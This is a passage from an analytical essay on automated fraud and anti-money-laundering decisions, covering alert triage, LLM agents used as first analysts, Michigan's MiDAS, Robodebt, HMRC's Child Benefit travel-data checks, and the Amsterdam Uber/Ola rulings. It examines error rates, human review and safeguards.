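*Do Transaction-Level and Actor-Level AML Queues Agree?* (2026) points out that when the number of analysts is fixed, the order of the queue already decides who gets reviewed. An alert that sits unread at the bottom for a year has much the same effect as one that software closed. A bank might therefore do better to let software close the least suspicious alerts and have analysts spend their time on the rest.

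Suppose a bank has 10,000 alerts a month, and 500 of them concern real laundering. The software closes the 5,000 least suspicious alerts, including ten of the real cases. At 20 minutes an alert, this saves analysts about 1,670 hours. If they use that time to catch more than ten cases they would otherwise have missed, the bank finds more laundering overall.

The objection is that nobody will learn about the ten mistakes. They make up one in 500 of the closed alerts, so an auditor who checks a random 100 has an 82% chance of finding none. To have a 95% chance of finding even one, the auditor must check about 1,300, which takes about 430 hours. That uses up about 26% of the time saved, so the software is still worthwhile, but a bank that checks only a small sample could easily conclude that its software makes no mistakes. Retraining the software on unchecked closures would then reinforce the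 mistakes, as it does with declined card payments. The audit also works only if the auditor can recognise laundering.

US rules require banks to keep few records that an auditor could check. FinCEN and the banking regulators said in October 2025 that a bank need not document a decision not to file a SAR, and that a short statement will usually be enough if it chooses to. They also said that a bank need not separately review a customer after filing a SAR to see whether the activity has continued, if its other controls are reasonably designed to catch it. ABA Banking Journal (2025) reports that an official at the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation told bankers they needn't look through the information by hand if nothing "pop[s] up on your automated system". That is sensible if the system monitors the right transactions, but TD Bank's did not, so an absence of alerts there would have meant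 very little.

Regulators have been more specific about software that files a report without an investigation. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, allowed one bank to do this in *Interpretive Letter #1166* (2019), which the 2025 guidance still cites. The permission covers structuring, the splitting of cash transactions to stay below the $10,000 threshold at which banks must report them. A run of deposits just under the threshold can itself be an objective reason for suspicion, whereas a person may need to look for an explanation when a customer's habits change.

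The bank must investigate by hand if the customer has an earlier SAR, if there are signs of anything besides structuring, or if another alert follows within 90 days. It also checks a sample of the reports it has filed. A wrong automatic report takes up some of FinCEN's time and leaves an innocent person's name in its files. If an alert is wrongly closed automatically, a launderer can keep operating, and checking filed reports won't reveal the mistake.

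European regulators have been warier of automation. *Automating Financial Crime Compliance*, by the Irish law firm Mason Hayes & Curran, describes a July 2025 opinion in which the European Banking Authority criticised the "unthinking use" of compliance software. In the United States, FinCEN proposed rules in April 2026 that would judge banks more on whether they identify actual threats, according to *AI vs Human Analysts in AML*, by Sanction Scanner, a company that sells screening software.

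### Language models as first analysts

Some developers now want language-model agents to do the first analyst's job. The prototype in *Agentic AI for Financial Crime Compliance* (2025) goes further, covering everything from opening an account to writing the suspicious activity report. But in *Explainable AML Triage with LLMs*, language models alone were not competitive at predicting which alerts were truly suspicious. They were more useful for gathering evidence and checking the reasons for a decision.

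In *AML Investigative Agent* (2026), Hawk, which sells an agent of this kind, reports testing it at the payments company Alviere. The agent worked through old alerts, and Hawk compared its decisions with those analysts had already made. Hawk says the agent escalated every confirmed true positive and claims "greater decision accuracy than analysts alone". The comparison can't establish greater accuracy unless somebody independently re-examined the cases where the agent and the analysts disagreed. If both had wrongly closed an alert about a launderer, the test would count both as right.

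*Can Open LLMs Clear Sanctions-Screening Alerts?* (2026) tested language models on sanctions screening, which matches customers' names against lists of people with whom banks must not deal. It had a better answer key because the researcher created artificial customers and so knew which were really on a list. The test used Turkish names with variant spellings. The models, which a bank can run on its own computers, sent far fewer alerts to second-level analysts than a fixed rule that applied the same policy. However, they also cleared about 2% of the listed people whom the rule had escalated, and different models missed people for different reasons.

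The models passed a safety test that the researcher had specified in advance, but only because of an error in the data, which the researcher discovered when running the fixed rule on the same cases. The paper concludes that people should review the alerts a model closes, not the ones it escalates. Most banks would have to reverse their current practice, which is to give escalated alerts a second review but usually not closed ones.

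Another approach, proposed in *Toward Auditable Fraud Detection* (2026), is to send a case to a person when the agent and a separate scoring model reach different conclusions. This would catch some mistakes, but not those that both systems make because they are missing the same records.

Such agents are known to handle missing records badly. *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents* (2026) tested them on security alerts from computer networks and found that they tended to dismiss real attacks when their searches returned nothing. For each of five existing methods, at least 97 of 225 investigations of real attacks included an empty search. The paper's own system had ten such cases, and it never reached a verdict on a real attack without finding some records. An agent at TD Bank that searched the monitoring data for suspicious cheques would have found almost none, and should not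 have closed the alert for that reason.

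## Michigan's automatic findings of unemployment fraud

From October 2013 to August 2015, Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency let software decide that people had committed fraud and then start collecting money from them. At a bank, by contrast, a person normally looks for an innocent explanation before the bank reports a customer. The Michigan Integrated Data Automated System (MiDAS) compared the wages that employers reported with what people on unemployment benefits had declared. It matched records and applied fixed rules, without a learned risk score. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan described the process in detail in its December 2020 ruling in *Cahoo v. Fast Enterprises LLC*, and called MiDAS "by no means a marvel of artificial intelligence".

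### From a wage record to a seized tax refund

An agency policy called income spreading created false mismatches. Employers often reported wages by the quarter, while benefits depend on weekly earnings. When the agency had no reliable weekly figures, it divided the quarter's wages evenly across the weeks.

Suppose a woman earns $1,300 a week for the first seven weeks of a 13-week quarter, then loses her job and draws $362 a week in benefits for the other six. Her employer reports $9,100 for the quarter. That averages $700 a week over all 13 weeks, so she appears to have worked during the six weeks when she claimed benefits. The records of a real claimant, Khadija Cole, show the same pattern. The agency found that she had earned $733.45 in every week from early April to late June 2014, and demanded back $362 for each week.

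After a mismatch, the process ran as follows:

1. MiDAS sent the claimant a questionnaire, either by post or through her online account with the agency.
2. She had 14 days to answer on paper or 10 days online.
3. If she didn't answer in time, the system found by default that she had intentionally misled the agency. Certain multiple-choice answers had the same result, even if she also indicated that she had not meant to give false information.
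4. MiDAS sent notices demanding the overpaid benefits and a penalty of up to four times that amount.
5. If she did not appeal within 30 days, it demanded payment with interest, then had her federal and state tax refunds intercepted. If the refunds did not cover the debt, the agency took part of her wages.

The woman in the example would owe $2,172 in benefits and $8,688 in penalties, although she had done nothing wrong.

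Fraud requires intent, which MiDAS could not assess. Matching wage records can at most reveal an overpayment, so MiDAS treated a ticked box or a missing reply as evidence of intent. A missing reply is weak evidence if the claimant never saw the question. Patti Jo Cahoo, for whom the case is named, last drew benefits in June 2013. In May 2014 the agency posted a questionnaire to her online account and emailed her to check it. A year later, because she had not replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud and demanded $7,095 plus a penalty of $28,380. Cahoo had agreed to monitor the account and admitted deleting some of the agency's emails, but she was no longer claiming benefits and had little reason to read them.

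The questionnaire also gave people little reason to take it seriously. A consulting firm, CSG Government Solutions, had advised the agency to explain the accusation on the form and make clear that a reply was required. The agency's new form did neither, though it invited claimants to add a statement and evidence. CSG had also recommended income spreading, fewer answers that would lead to a finding of honest error, and an end to a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud.

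Appealing on time did not always stop the agency from seizing money. In December 2014 the agency told Grant Bauserman that he owed $19,910. According to the Michigan Supreme Court's *Bauserman v. Unemployment Ins. Agency* (2022), he protested within the deadline, but the agency still intercepted his tax refund in June 2015. In September 2015 it concluded that he had been entitled to his benefits, and it later returned the money.

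Some findings may also have rested on incomplete data. Government Technology's *Michigan Integrated Data Automated System Experiences 93 Percent Error Rate*, which republishes Detroit Free Press reporting, describes a fault in importing records that often led MiDAS to accuse people without all the information it needed.

Automation sped up decisions but did not necessarily detect overpayments sooner. MiDAS could decide and close a pending case within seconds, usually at night, yet the fraud finding against Cahoo came 23 months after her last benefit payment.

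### How many findings were wrong

Several error rates for MiDAS are in circulation, and they refer to different sets of cases.

| Result announced | Cases reviewed | Findings not upheld | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| September 2015 | 7,328 withdrawn from appeal | 6,746 | 92% |
| December 2016 | 22,427 decided by computer alone | 20,965 | 93% |
| May 2017 | 14,454 with some staff involvement | 6,872 | 47.5% |
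| August 2017 | 40,195 decided by computer | about 34,000 | 85% |
| August 2017 | 22,589 referred to an investigator | about 9,900 | 44% |
| August 2017 | 62,784, the two sets above combined | 43,928 | 70% |

The 92% concerns people who appealed. FOX 17 (2015) reported that the agency had withdrawn about 8,500 cases from an overloaded appeals system and that its staff had upheld 582 of the first 7,328. The state's Auditor General published a similar figure in February 2016, which Open Minds' *Michigan's Automated Unemployment Claims System Wrongly Accused At Least 20,000 Of Fraud* (2017) gives as 8% of findings affirmed on appeal. The Auditor General's figure may come from the withdrawn cases. As with appeals against Meta's bans, neither figure can represent everyone MiDAS accused.

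The better-known 93% error rate comes from the agency's own review with the US Department of Labor. Michigan Building Trades' *Enhanced state reviews take second look at false unemployment claims* (2017) gives the exact count, which puts precision at about 7%.

The agency then reviewed the rest of the cases in which people had not appealed. The Michigan Talent Investment Agency's *Michigan's unemployment agency completes review of fraud determination cases* (2017) gives final reversal rates of 85% for computer-decided cases and 44% for cases with staff involvement, and SBAM's *UIA to refund $20.8M after nearly 70% fraud cases overturned* gives the overall total. If the 40,195 computer-decided cases include all 22,427 from the first review, the agency reversed about 74% of the others. It did not explain why this share was lower than in the first review. In May it expected to find staff involvement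 in about 28,000 cases, over 5,000 more than in the final count, so it may have reclassified some.

Sources also differ on the number of people involved. In May 2017, the agency estimated that the cases under review involved about 40,000 people, including those whose fraud findings it later upheld. Its final count was 49,910 people, some with more than one case. Bridge Michigan, however, reports that MiDAS flagged 40,000 people who had made valid claims. The "at least 20,000" in several headlines seems to be the number of cases, not people, reversed in the first review (20,965).

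The agency said that most people whose fraud findings it reversed had received money they were not entitled to, but had not intended to commit fraud. Some may have been guilty, because when a finding rested on averaged wages, the agency reversed it unless the employer supplied weekly figures, and employers often didn't. The agency needed to support an accusation of fraud before charging a fourfold penalty. The reviews therefore show how often it couldn't do so, but they don't show how much fraud MiDAS missed.

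### Staff who applied the same rules

The error rates of 85% for computer-only cases and 44% for cases involving staff don't show that involving staff roughly halves the errors, because the two groups differed from the start. According to the Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *UIA reviewing remaining cases of potential fraud identified by computer* (2017), the staff cases had also involved contact with the claimant. This contact gave claimants a chance to explain discrepancies, whereas those who never saw the questionnaire were found guilty by default. The agency also did not assign cases to staff at random, and it reviewed many of the computer-only cases a year earlier than the staff cases. To measure the effect of staff involvement, it would have had to divide similar flags randomly between staff and software, then have the same reviewers check both groups without knowing which was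 which.

It is also not always clear who made a decision. MiDAS recorded a name beside each stage of a case and used the word "batch" when the software had acted. In Kristen Mendyk's case, an employee opened three fraud cases, and the software, recorded as "batch", then decided and closed them within seconds, between 8 p.m. and 1 a.m. An agency witness nevertheless attributed the decisions to an examiner. In Michelle Davison's case, employees' names appear beside nearly every stage. The post office returned a notice as undeliverable, and she later phoned to give a new address, but nobody sent the questionnaire again, and the agency also found fraud against her.

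Staff and software followed the same "logic trees", the agency's fixed sequences of questions and outcomes, which required a finding of fraud when a reply was missing. Staff took part in these decisions but could not overturn them, so their involvement was not full human review.

The agency's breakdown of the reversals supports this. The Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency's *Unemployment Insurance Agency making progress in reviewing insurance fraud determinations* (2017) attributes 72% of reversals among the first 14,454 staff cases to averaged wages. Those reversals, about 4,950 findings, make up 34% of all cases reviewed, compared with 13% for reversals for every other reason. An employee who carefully checked the averaging would have found the arithmetic correct and confirmed the accusation, because the fault was in the policy. Another 15% of reversals came after the agency reached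 the claimant and got new information, which suggests that the original contact had often been inadequate.

The 44% shows that an agency can involve staff in thousands of decisions and still be unable to defend nearly half of them, but it doesn't measure how well people judge fraud cases when they are free to investigate.

CSG had proposed that MiDAS only recommend an outcome, which an examiner would then review. But an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval, so it would have been easier to agree, as it was for the clerks in Polish job centres.

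### The agency's defence

In August 2015, Sharon Moffett-Massey, the agency's director since April 2014, ordered staff to turn off automatic fraud decisions after employees told her the system was finding fraud too often. The next month, a Labor Department official wrote to her that a fraud determination "may not be made by an automated system" and required a full investigation. She replied that her staff had searched the federal rules and found no such limit. The U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan recounts the exchange in a 2021 ruling. In November 2015, the Labor Department formally found that the practice had broken federal regulations.

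Moffett-Massey later testified that the system had "a hiccup here or there" but did what the agency expected. That may be true, since MiDAS applied the rules the agency gave it. Stephen Geskey, who ran the policy unit, testified that he had advised against using the logic trees to make fraud findings and that his recommendation was not followed.

The agency could also argue that claimants had agreed to keep their addresses current and read their online accounts. Associated Press (2017) quotes the head of the agency's parent department as saying that the agency could not "unilaterally" lower the 400% penalties set by state law. But the law did not require the agency to treat a missing reply as proof of intent.

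The two private contractors, FAST Enterprises (which built MiDAS) and CSG, argued instead that automatic adjudication was a "myth" because the software used no artificial intelligence and staff had taken part in the cases. The judge replied that the plaintiffs objected to rigid rules that produced an automatic result and to notices that left out what they were accused of, and had never complained about artificial intelligence.

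### Three lawsuits

A federal lawsuit against agency officials, *Zynda v. Arwood*, ended in a settlement in early 2017. The state agreed to suspend collection on the automatic findings and to review them. The review eventually led to refunds of more than $20.8 million.

Bauserman sued for damages in state court, arguing that the agency had taken his property without meaningful notice or a chance to be heard. In July 2022 the Michigan Supreme Court ruled 4–3 that people can seek damages from the state when it violates their constitutional rights, unless the constitution leaves enforcement to another branch or an adequate remedy already exists. The dissenting judges thought either that only the legislature could create such a claim or that the court's existing test ruled it out. The ruling let the lawsuit proceed but did not decide whether MiDAS had violated anyone's rights. The state then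 settled for $20 million.

Cahoo and the other federal plaintiffs had less success. In 2019 an appeals court allowed their case to go ahead because they alleged that MiDAS had cut off benefits without notice or a hearing. But the evidence showed that none of the four remaining plaintiffs had had ongoing benefits cut off, and that the agency had sent all of them notices, with a right of appeal, months or years before it took any money. The same court therefore granted immunity to Moffett-Massey and Geskey in 2023 (in the decision FindLaw publishes as *Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc*). It said that no earlier case had clearly established that such a procedure was unlawful, and left open whether the questionnaires and notices were constitutional. Claims against the two contractors were still pending then.

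### Manual review and its backlog

Michigan has since passed a law that forbids fraud findings based solely on discrepancies identified by a computer. The agency also stopped collecting money while an appeal is pending (Michigan Unemployment Insurance Agency, *Unemployment Insurance Agency reaches agreement in suit over computer determined fraud cases*, 2017). It kept MiDAS for years, and in April 2024 it was still working with the consulting firm Deloitte on a replacement, according to Michigan Public (2024).

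Returning decisions to staff did not prevent delays. Michigan Capitol Confidential summarises a state audit covering January 2020 to early December 2022, when the pandemic greatly increased claims. The agency recorded 300,000 fraud referrals and closed 99.9% of them after manual review. It also opened 2.1 million fraud investigations, and more than a quarter were unfinished at the end of the period. In nearly 80% of its open investigations, it had not paid the claim. Some of those claims were presumably fraudulent, but an honest claimant would have waited without benefits, and this time without a finding to appeal.

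### The same shortcut in Australia

Robodebt, the Australian data-matching scheme, also averaged income, spreading a person's annual income evenly over fortnights and comparing it with what she had reported. Staff had previously investigated discrepancies, often by asking employers for wage records. Under Robodebt, recipients had to find old payslips or bank statements themselves, and if they didn't, the averaged figure could become the debt. Someone who had worked for half a year and honestly claimed benefits for the other half could therefore receive a bill. The notices normally demanded repayment without alleging fraud, so they did not carry MiDAS's fourfold penalties. In November 2019 the government conceded in court that one such debt was unlawful, and in 2020 it promised to refund A$721 million. A royal commission concluded in 2023 that the scheme was "neither fair nor legal".

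## UK Child Benefit stopped on travel records

Agencies in Michigan and Australia made false findings by averaging earnings that people had actually received. HM Revenue & Customs (HMRC), the UK tax authority, made a different mistake in 2025 when it stopped Child Benefit payments to thousands of parents because it had no record of them returning from a trip abroad.

HMRC pays Child Benefit to about 6.9 million families, at £27.05 a week for the first child and £17.90 for each further child. Parents normally have to live in the UK to receive it, but they don't have to reconfirm their eligibility until the child is 16. A family that emigrates soon after a birth and tells nobody could keep collecting the money for well over a decade. The National Audit Office's *HMRC's use of travel data to tackle fraud and error* (2026) describes how HMRC looked for such families by matching claimants against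 travel records from the Home Office, the interior ministry. The process compared two sets of past records and did not use a learned risk score.

### A missing return

The travel records come mainly from the passenger details that airlines send the Home Office before a flight. The UK does not collect border control data on people leaving, and the Home Office's data-sharing systems don't include its records of people entering. A parent therefore appeared to have left the country if the match found a record of her flight out but none of a return within 12 weeks.

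She might have emigrated, but the same gap could appear for other reasons:

- She came home by ferry or through the Channel Tunnel, when HMRC's match used only flights.
- She flew out of Belfast, flew back to Dublin and crossed the land border into Northern Ireland.
- She cancelled the trip after the airline had sent her details. The Detail's *HMRC child benefit crackdown under investigation after thousands of families wrongly targeted* describes unused bookings that HMRC took as signs of emigration.
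- The record was wrong or belonged to somebody else.

A bank can correct its totals once a late card payment arrives, but if the match leaves out a ferry crossing, the record of it never arrives. Waiting makes the error worse because the claimant's supposed absence gets longer every week.

A small share of missing records can produce more false flags than there are emigrants still claiming. Suppose that, out of 200,000 families, 2,000 have emigrated and are still claiming, while another 100,000 take one trip abroad and return that year. If 3% of those returns leave no record, the match flags 3,000 families who live in the UK along with the 2,000 emigrants, so 60% of its flags are wrong. False flags outnumber true ones if more than 2% of returns are missing. Families that travel often are at greater risk because each trip is another chance for a record to go missing. At the 3% rate, a family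 that takes five trips has about a 14% chance of at least one missing record.

### The pilot in 2024

HMRC tested the method between March and December 2024 on a random sample of 200,000 claimants. The Home Office returned 4,262 matches. HMRC set aside 79 of them, for example because the claimant had died or was already under investigation, which left 4,183.

Experienced staff then looked up each parent in the Pay As You Earn (PAYE) system, through which employers report wages and deduct tax. If a parent seemed to have had a UK job during or after the supposed absence, staff dropped the case and the payments continued. This check removed 527 cases, but it could not help self-employed parents, who don't appear in PAYE.

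HMRC opened enquiries into the other 3,656 parents. It suspended their payments immediately and wrote to ask for proof that they lived in the UK. Staff assessed any evidence the parents sent, and those who didn't reply lost the benefit. HMRC found 2,245 parents ineligible and 1,411 eligible. Even with the payroll check, 39% of the suspensions affected families who were entitled to the money.

The government's first figures were more favourable. In November 2025, Treasury minister Dan Tomlinson put the number of eligible parents at 933 and the wrongful payments prevented at around £17 million (Tomlinson, *Child Benefit*, 2025). The National Audit Office gives £15 million and doesn't explain why either figure changed.

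The pilot's travel match flagged 1,938 parents whom HMRC later cleared through PAYE or after an enquiry. They made up about 1% of the eligible families in the sample but 46% of the cases HMRC investigated. Before expanding the scheme, HMRC estimated that it would affect less than 1% of Child Benefit recipients and place a "small additional administrational burden" on eligible ones. The estimate may well have been right, but it did not cover how many of the suspensions would be mistakes.

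### The rollout in August 2025

HMRC had planned to run the larger scheme with staff experienced in checking tax credits, but they weren't available in time. HMRC used temporary staff instead and decided that the PAYE check was too complicated for them to do at the start. At a workshop in May 2025, officials moved the check to the end of the process, after the suspension. No senior official was responsible for the scheme as a whole, and nobody formally assessed the risks of the change.

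Ministers gave other accounts of why the check was left out. Tomlinson said in an answer on 7 November that HMRC had "inadvertently omitted" it, but 12 days later the Treasury said in *Child Benefit* (2025) that HMRC had excluded it "to streamline the process". The workshop supports the later account.

Two other changes made the checks harder on parents. The Home Office searched for absences over the previous five years instead of 12 months. HMRC had not planned this and noticed it only after the rollout began. Some parents were therefore flagged for absences that ended before their child was born. HMRC also sent a 14-page letter with more than 70 questions to everyone who had travelled to the European Economic Area, and a shorter one to parents who had gone elsewhere. Both groups had to send bank statements, a letter from the child's school, a patient summary from a doctor, and tickets showing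 when they had left and returned. Parents who had cancelled their trip would not have had these tickets.

HMRC opened a few hundred enquiries a week in August and several thousand a week by October. It suspended payments in 23,794 cases. Calls from parents rose sharply, and around mid-October HMRC realised it had to act. It still opened 5,240 enquiries in the week beginning 20 October, more than in any other week, before stopping at the end of the month.

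HMRC then ran a simpler PAYE check on every open case. By mid-November this had restored 5,327 payments without the parents having to do anything. Other parents could confirm by phone, without documents, that they lived in the UK. Those who hadn't replied got another four weeks to respond.

HMRC has no data on how long it took to restore payments, so the average wait is unknown. Going by the dates, a parent suspended in early August whose payments resumed after the PAYE check in mid-November would have waited roughly 14 weeks, while one suspended in late October would have waited three or four. HMRC's later figures suggest that it confirmed the eligibility of about 1,600 parents only in 2026, at least two months after their payments stopped. It backdated the payments, but families had to manage without the money in the meantime.

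By April 2026, HMRC had paid £3,200 in compensation to 51 people. It cites this and the low number of complaints as signs that the harm was limited. But parents had to show financial loss or distress to get compensation, and some may have been unwilling to fill in another form after spending weeks proving where they lived.

### How many parents were eligible

The most widely reported numbers were wrong. HMRC's chief executive, John-Paul Marks, told MPs in January 2026 that HMRC had confirmed 14,994 parents as eligible by the end of November and 17,048 by the end of December (Treasury Committee, *Oral evidence*, 2026). HMRC later found that it had counted cases it had assessed but never opened, and explained this in a letter summarised in Beyond the Vote's *Correspondence from HMRC on update on Child Benefit compliance exercise* (2026).

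Marks (2026) gives the corrected figures in a letter to the committee dated 2 September. HMRC had confirmed about 10,800 parents as eligible by November and 12,800 by December. By 27 July 2026 the total had reached 14,400, or 61% of the closed cases, and HMRC had found 9,300 parents ineligible. The uncorrected November figure is close to the final total only by coincidence.

The National Audit Office's *HMRC must apply lessons from innovative attempts to reduce Child Benefit fraud* gives a lower number, saying that HMRC suspended payments to "over 8000" eligible claimants without warning. That number seems to leave out the 5,327 claimants whose payments HMRC also suspended but restored after the PAYE check.

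Neither final figure reliably shows where parents lived. Parents who confirmed their residence by phone had to prove very little, so some of the 14,400 may have been abroad. HMRC also stops the benefit if a parent never replies. The number found ineligible rose from about 1,000 in December to 9,600 in February, after the extended deadlines had passed, which suggests that most were found ineligible because they hadn't replied.

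Many of MiDAS's fraud findings in Michigan were also based on people not replying. Silence is better evidence here, because a parent who still lives in the UK has a good reason to phone when the money stops. HMRC also treated it as grounds to end a benefit, not as proof of fraud. Only around 300 cases had gone through a formal reconsideration by the end of April, so there is little sign that thousands of the parents who didn't reply were still living in the UK. Some may have been, particularly if the letter went to an old address.

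Northern Ireland had by far the worst results. Of 826 parents there who received an enquiry, 744 were eligible, so 90% of the suspensions were wrong. Jonathan Athow, a senior HMRC official, told the Treasury Committee that the pilot had probably included only about 140 cases from Northern Ireland, perhaps too few for the problem to show. But at the same error rate, about 126 of those 140 would have been false flags, which should have been noticeable to anyone who looked at Northern Ireland separately.

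However, the land border does not explain the overall error rate. Excluding Northern Ireland raises the share of parents found ineligible only from 39% to 40%.

### Three safeguards

A cross-check, human review and prior notice protect people in different ways, and the rollout was short of all three.

A cross-check compares the flag with a second source that does not have the same gaps. A payslip from a British employer is useful because it doesn't depend on how the parent came home. In the pilot, people did this check by hand, but software could do a simple version, and HMRC now runs one before contacting anybody. The lack of a cross-check accounts for only part of the harm. The later PAYE check cleared 5,327 parents, about 37% of those eventually found eligible, so if HMRC had run it in August, it would still have suspended payments to some 9,000 eligible families.

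HMRC told the National Audit Office that it used no automated decision-making, and that staff opened the enquiries, suspended the payments and decided who was eligible. *Correspondence from HMRC to the Chair of Treasury Committee* (Beyond the Vote, 2025) reports a narrower claim by Marks in November 2025, that "no automated decisions" had ended anyone's entitlement. Both statements may be true, but without the payroll records, the temporary staff had almost nothing that could reveal a return journey missing from the travel records, such as a ferry trip home. They could see whether a claimant had died. Meaningful review began only when parents who had already lost their payments sent in evidence.

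Prior notice lets parents respond before their benefit is stopped. They know whether they came home, so they can correct an error that no government database shows. The pilot also gave no prior notice, so the rollout extended this weakness to many more people.

The safeguards have different effects in the earlier example. Suppose a payroll check clears a third of the 3,000 families wrongly flagged, and nine in ten eligible families reply when HMRC gives them a month's notice.

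| Safeguard | Eligible families asked for proof | Eligible families who lose payments |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 3,000 | 3,000 |
| Payroll check only | 2,000 | 2,000 |
| Prior notice only | 3,000 | 300 |
| Both | 2,000 | 200 |

Adding a reviewer who saw only the travel records would not change any row of the table. The payroll check saves people from having to reply, and notice before payments stop protects their income. Notice works less well if the letter is hard to understand or never arrives, and the assumption that nine in ten eligible families reply in time is a guess. Even if only half of them did, notice alone would halve the number who lost payments, a larger reduction than the payroll check achieves in the example.

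### HMRC's justification

HMRC's main argument for using travel records is that the alternative would burden far more people, because it would mean asking all 6.9 million families to confirm regularly that they still live in the UK. Tomlinson called the data match "considerably more proportionate". HMRC also estimates that it lost £270 million, or 2% of Child Benefit spending, to fraud and error in 2024–25, and families moving abroad was among the most common causes.

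That is a good argument for using travel records to decide whom to ask, but not for suspending payments before asking. HMRC defended immediate suspension by saying it matched the approach in similar small schemes, and it took the 61% of pilot enquiries that found an ineligible parent as confirmation. Revenuebenefits' *HMRC child benefit checks* reproduces an early statement on the rollout in which HMRC was still "confident that the majority have been suspended correctly", although the majority had not been.

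A month's notice would also have been cheap. A family with two children gets about £195 a month at current rates. If all 9,300 ineligible families had two children and HMRC had paid each of them for one more month, this would have cost about £1.8 million, or 3% of the £60 million that HMRC estimates the rollout saved. HMRC could have tried to recover some of the extra payments.

The £60 million figure is uncertain. It is about £6,300 for each ineligible claim, or nearly three years of payments to a family with two children, so it presumably includes money HMRC would have paid in future years if the claims had gone undetected. HMRC had expected to save £128 million in the first year by finding 20,475 ineligible claims, also about £6,300 each. The shortfall therefore comes from finding fewer than half as many ineligible claims as planned, partly because HMRC stopped opening enquiries. Both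 totals are gross, and HMRC has not yet calculated what it spent on correcting the mistakes.

### The restart in March 2026

HMRC restarted the checks in March 2026 with a different order of steps. The Home Office match now includes ferry and Channel Tunnel records. HMRC then excludes anyone who appears to still be working in the UK, people from Northern Ireland who travelled to Ireland, and cases where the child was born after the absence. It writes to the remaining parents and keeps paying them for at least a month. If they don't reply, it suspends the payments and gives them another month before it decides. Parents can send evidence online, and the first letter is much shorter than before.

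At first HMRC opened only 50 enquiries a week, and a separate team checked how staff had handled every case. The three stages compare as follows:

| | Pilot, 2024 | Rollout, 2025 | Restart, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Payroll check | Before the enquiry | After suspension | Before the enquiry |
| Payments suspended | At once | At once | After a month without a reply |
| Decision to suspend | Staff | Staff, many of them temporary | Staff |
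| Enquiries opened | 3,656 | 23,794 | Almost 4,100 by 27 July |
| Found eligible | 39% | 61% | Just over half of about 650 closed cases |
| Estimated savings | £15 million | £60 million | Not yet published |
| Average wait for restored payments | Not published | Not recorded | Not published |

Marks presents the results of the restart as an improvement because almost half the closed cases were ineligible, compared with 39% in the rollout. But the rollout's figure includes 5,327 cases that the PAYE check would now remove beforehand. Without them, it would be about 51%, so the other changes to case selection have not yet visibly made the flags more accurate.

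It is too early to know what share of the restart's cases are ineligible, because most of the new enquiries are still open and the first to close are not typical. Eligible parents tend to answer quickly, while HMRC has to wait for deadlines to pass before it can rule against those who don't. The ineligible share of the rollout's closed cases rose from 8% in November 2025 to 41% by February, and the restart's share could rise too.

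Roughly half the enquiries still go to parents who are entitled to the benefit, but those who reply within the month should keep their payments throughout, because HMRC enquires before suspending them. HMRC expects a suspension to last up to about five weeks before it makes a decision. It has not published how many eligible parents miss the first deadline and lose payments.

In his September letter, Marks accepted that HMRC had made errors and said it would carry out all of the National Audit Office's recommendations. He also said the scheme had moved from its cautious first phase into normal operation. HMRC now expects to save less than the £350 million over five years that the government announced in 2024. To make up some of the difference, it proposes to search for absences over a longer period, as the 2025 rollout did by accident. This time it promises to exclude absences from before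 the parent's claim began and not to investigate the same person twice over the same trip.

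## Automatic suspension of ride-hailing drivers and the law on it

HMRC maintained that its staff, not software, had stopped parents' payments. Uber made a similar claim about drivers it had removed for fraud. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal examined that claim closely in its ruling of 4 April 2023 on three linked cases, which a group of drivers, mostly from the UK, had brought against Uber and Ola, a ride-hailing company based in Bangalore. The drivers relied on the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU law on personal data, which restricts important decisions made by software alone and entitles the people affected to an explanation. Their case therefore depended largely on whether a person had really taken part in the decisions.

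### What the fraud flags were based on

Uber's software looked for signs of fraud in how drivers used the app and carried out trips. UK Human Rights Blog's *Amsterdam Court orders reinstatement of Uber drivers dismissed by algorithm* (2021) mentions two of the grounds Uber gave to drivers: irregular trips, and software that manipulates the driver app, for instance by faking the phone's location. Reuters' *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions* reports that Uber's systems also flagged drivers who seemed to take detours to inflate the fare, or to accept trips they did not intend to complete.

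Any of these patterns can have an innocent cause. A driver may take a longer route because a road is closed or the passenger wants to stop at a cash machine, or cancel a trip because the passenger didn't show up. The location record shows where the car went but not the reason, such as a passenger's request.

Ola calculated a "fraud probability score" for each driver. In a first ruling on the case, the Amsterdam District Court classed this as profiling, because Ola used personal data to build a risk profile that predicted a driver's behaviour (WageIndicator's *March 2021*). Ola also kept an "earnings profile", and used both in automated decisions about who was offered work and at what rate (Privacy International's *Dutch court rules Uber and Ola Cabs drivers are employees*, a misleading title, since the 2023 rulings did not concern employment status). A driver with a high fraud score could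 therefore lose income without being suspended or even accused.

The drivers sued for information, so the court did not have to decide whether any of them had cheated. The rulings are therefore evidence of how the companies made decisions, but not of how often those decisions were wrong. Neither company seems to have published a false positive rate or the precision of its flags.

### Two employees in Kraków

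Uber said a flag only started an investigation. A specialised team looked into the facts, using internal protocols and its own experience, and two of its members had to agree before Uber deactivated an account. In March 2021 the District Court accepted this as "meaningful human intervention", according to the law firm De Clercq.

Two reviewers can be a strong safeguard if they work separately. If each wrongly confirms one false flag in five, both will confirm only one in 25. But if the second trusts the first, the error rate stays at one in five. The written procedure is the same in both cases, so a court needs to know what the reviewers actually did.

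The Court of Appeal found that Uber had not shown its reviewers' work to be "much more than a purely symbolic act". According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the reviewers worked in Kraków, had no personal contact with the drivers and never heard their side. Uber gave no examples or figures for cases in which staff spoke to a driver after the first warning and temporary block and used the conversation to decide whether to make the block permanent. The trade publication TaxiPoint adds that Uber had not made the reviewers' qualifications clear.

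Fountain Court, a London barristers' chambers, confirms that the appeal court overturned the 2021 finding and treated the decisions as solely automated. WageIndicator reports the opposite result in its closing lines, apparently by mistake.

This finding was about what Uber had proved. Its staff may have studied some cases carefully, but only Uber had the records that could show it. Its messages to drivers didn't help its case. According to BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*, Uber told four drivers that their deactivation for fraud was final, but only one of the messages described the behaviour that had led to it.

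### Which decisions the court held to be automated

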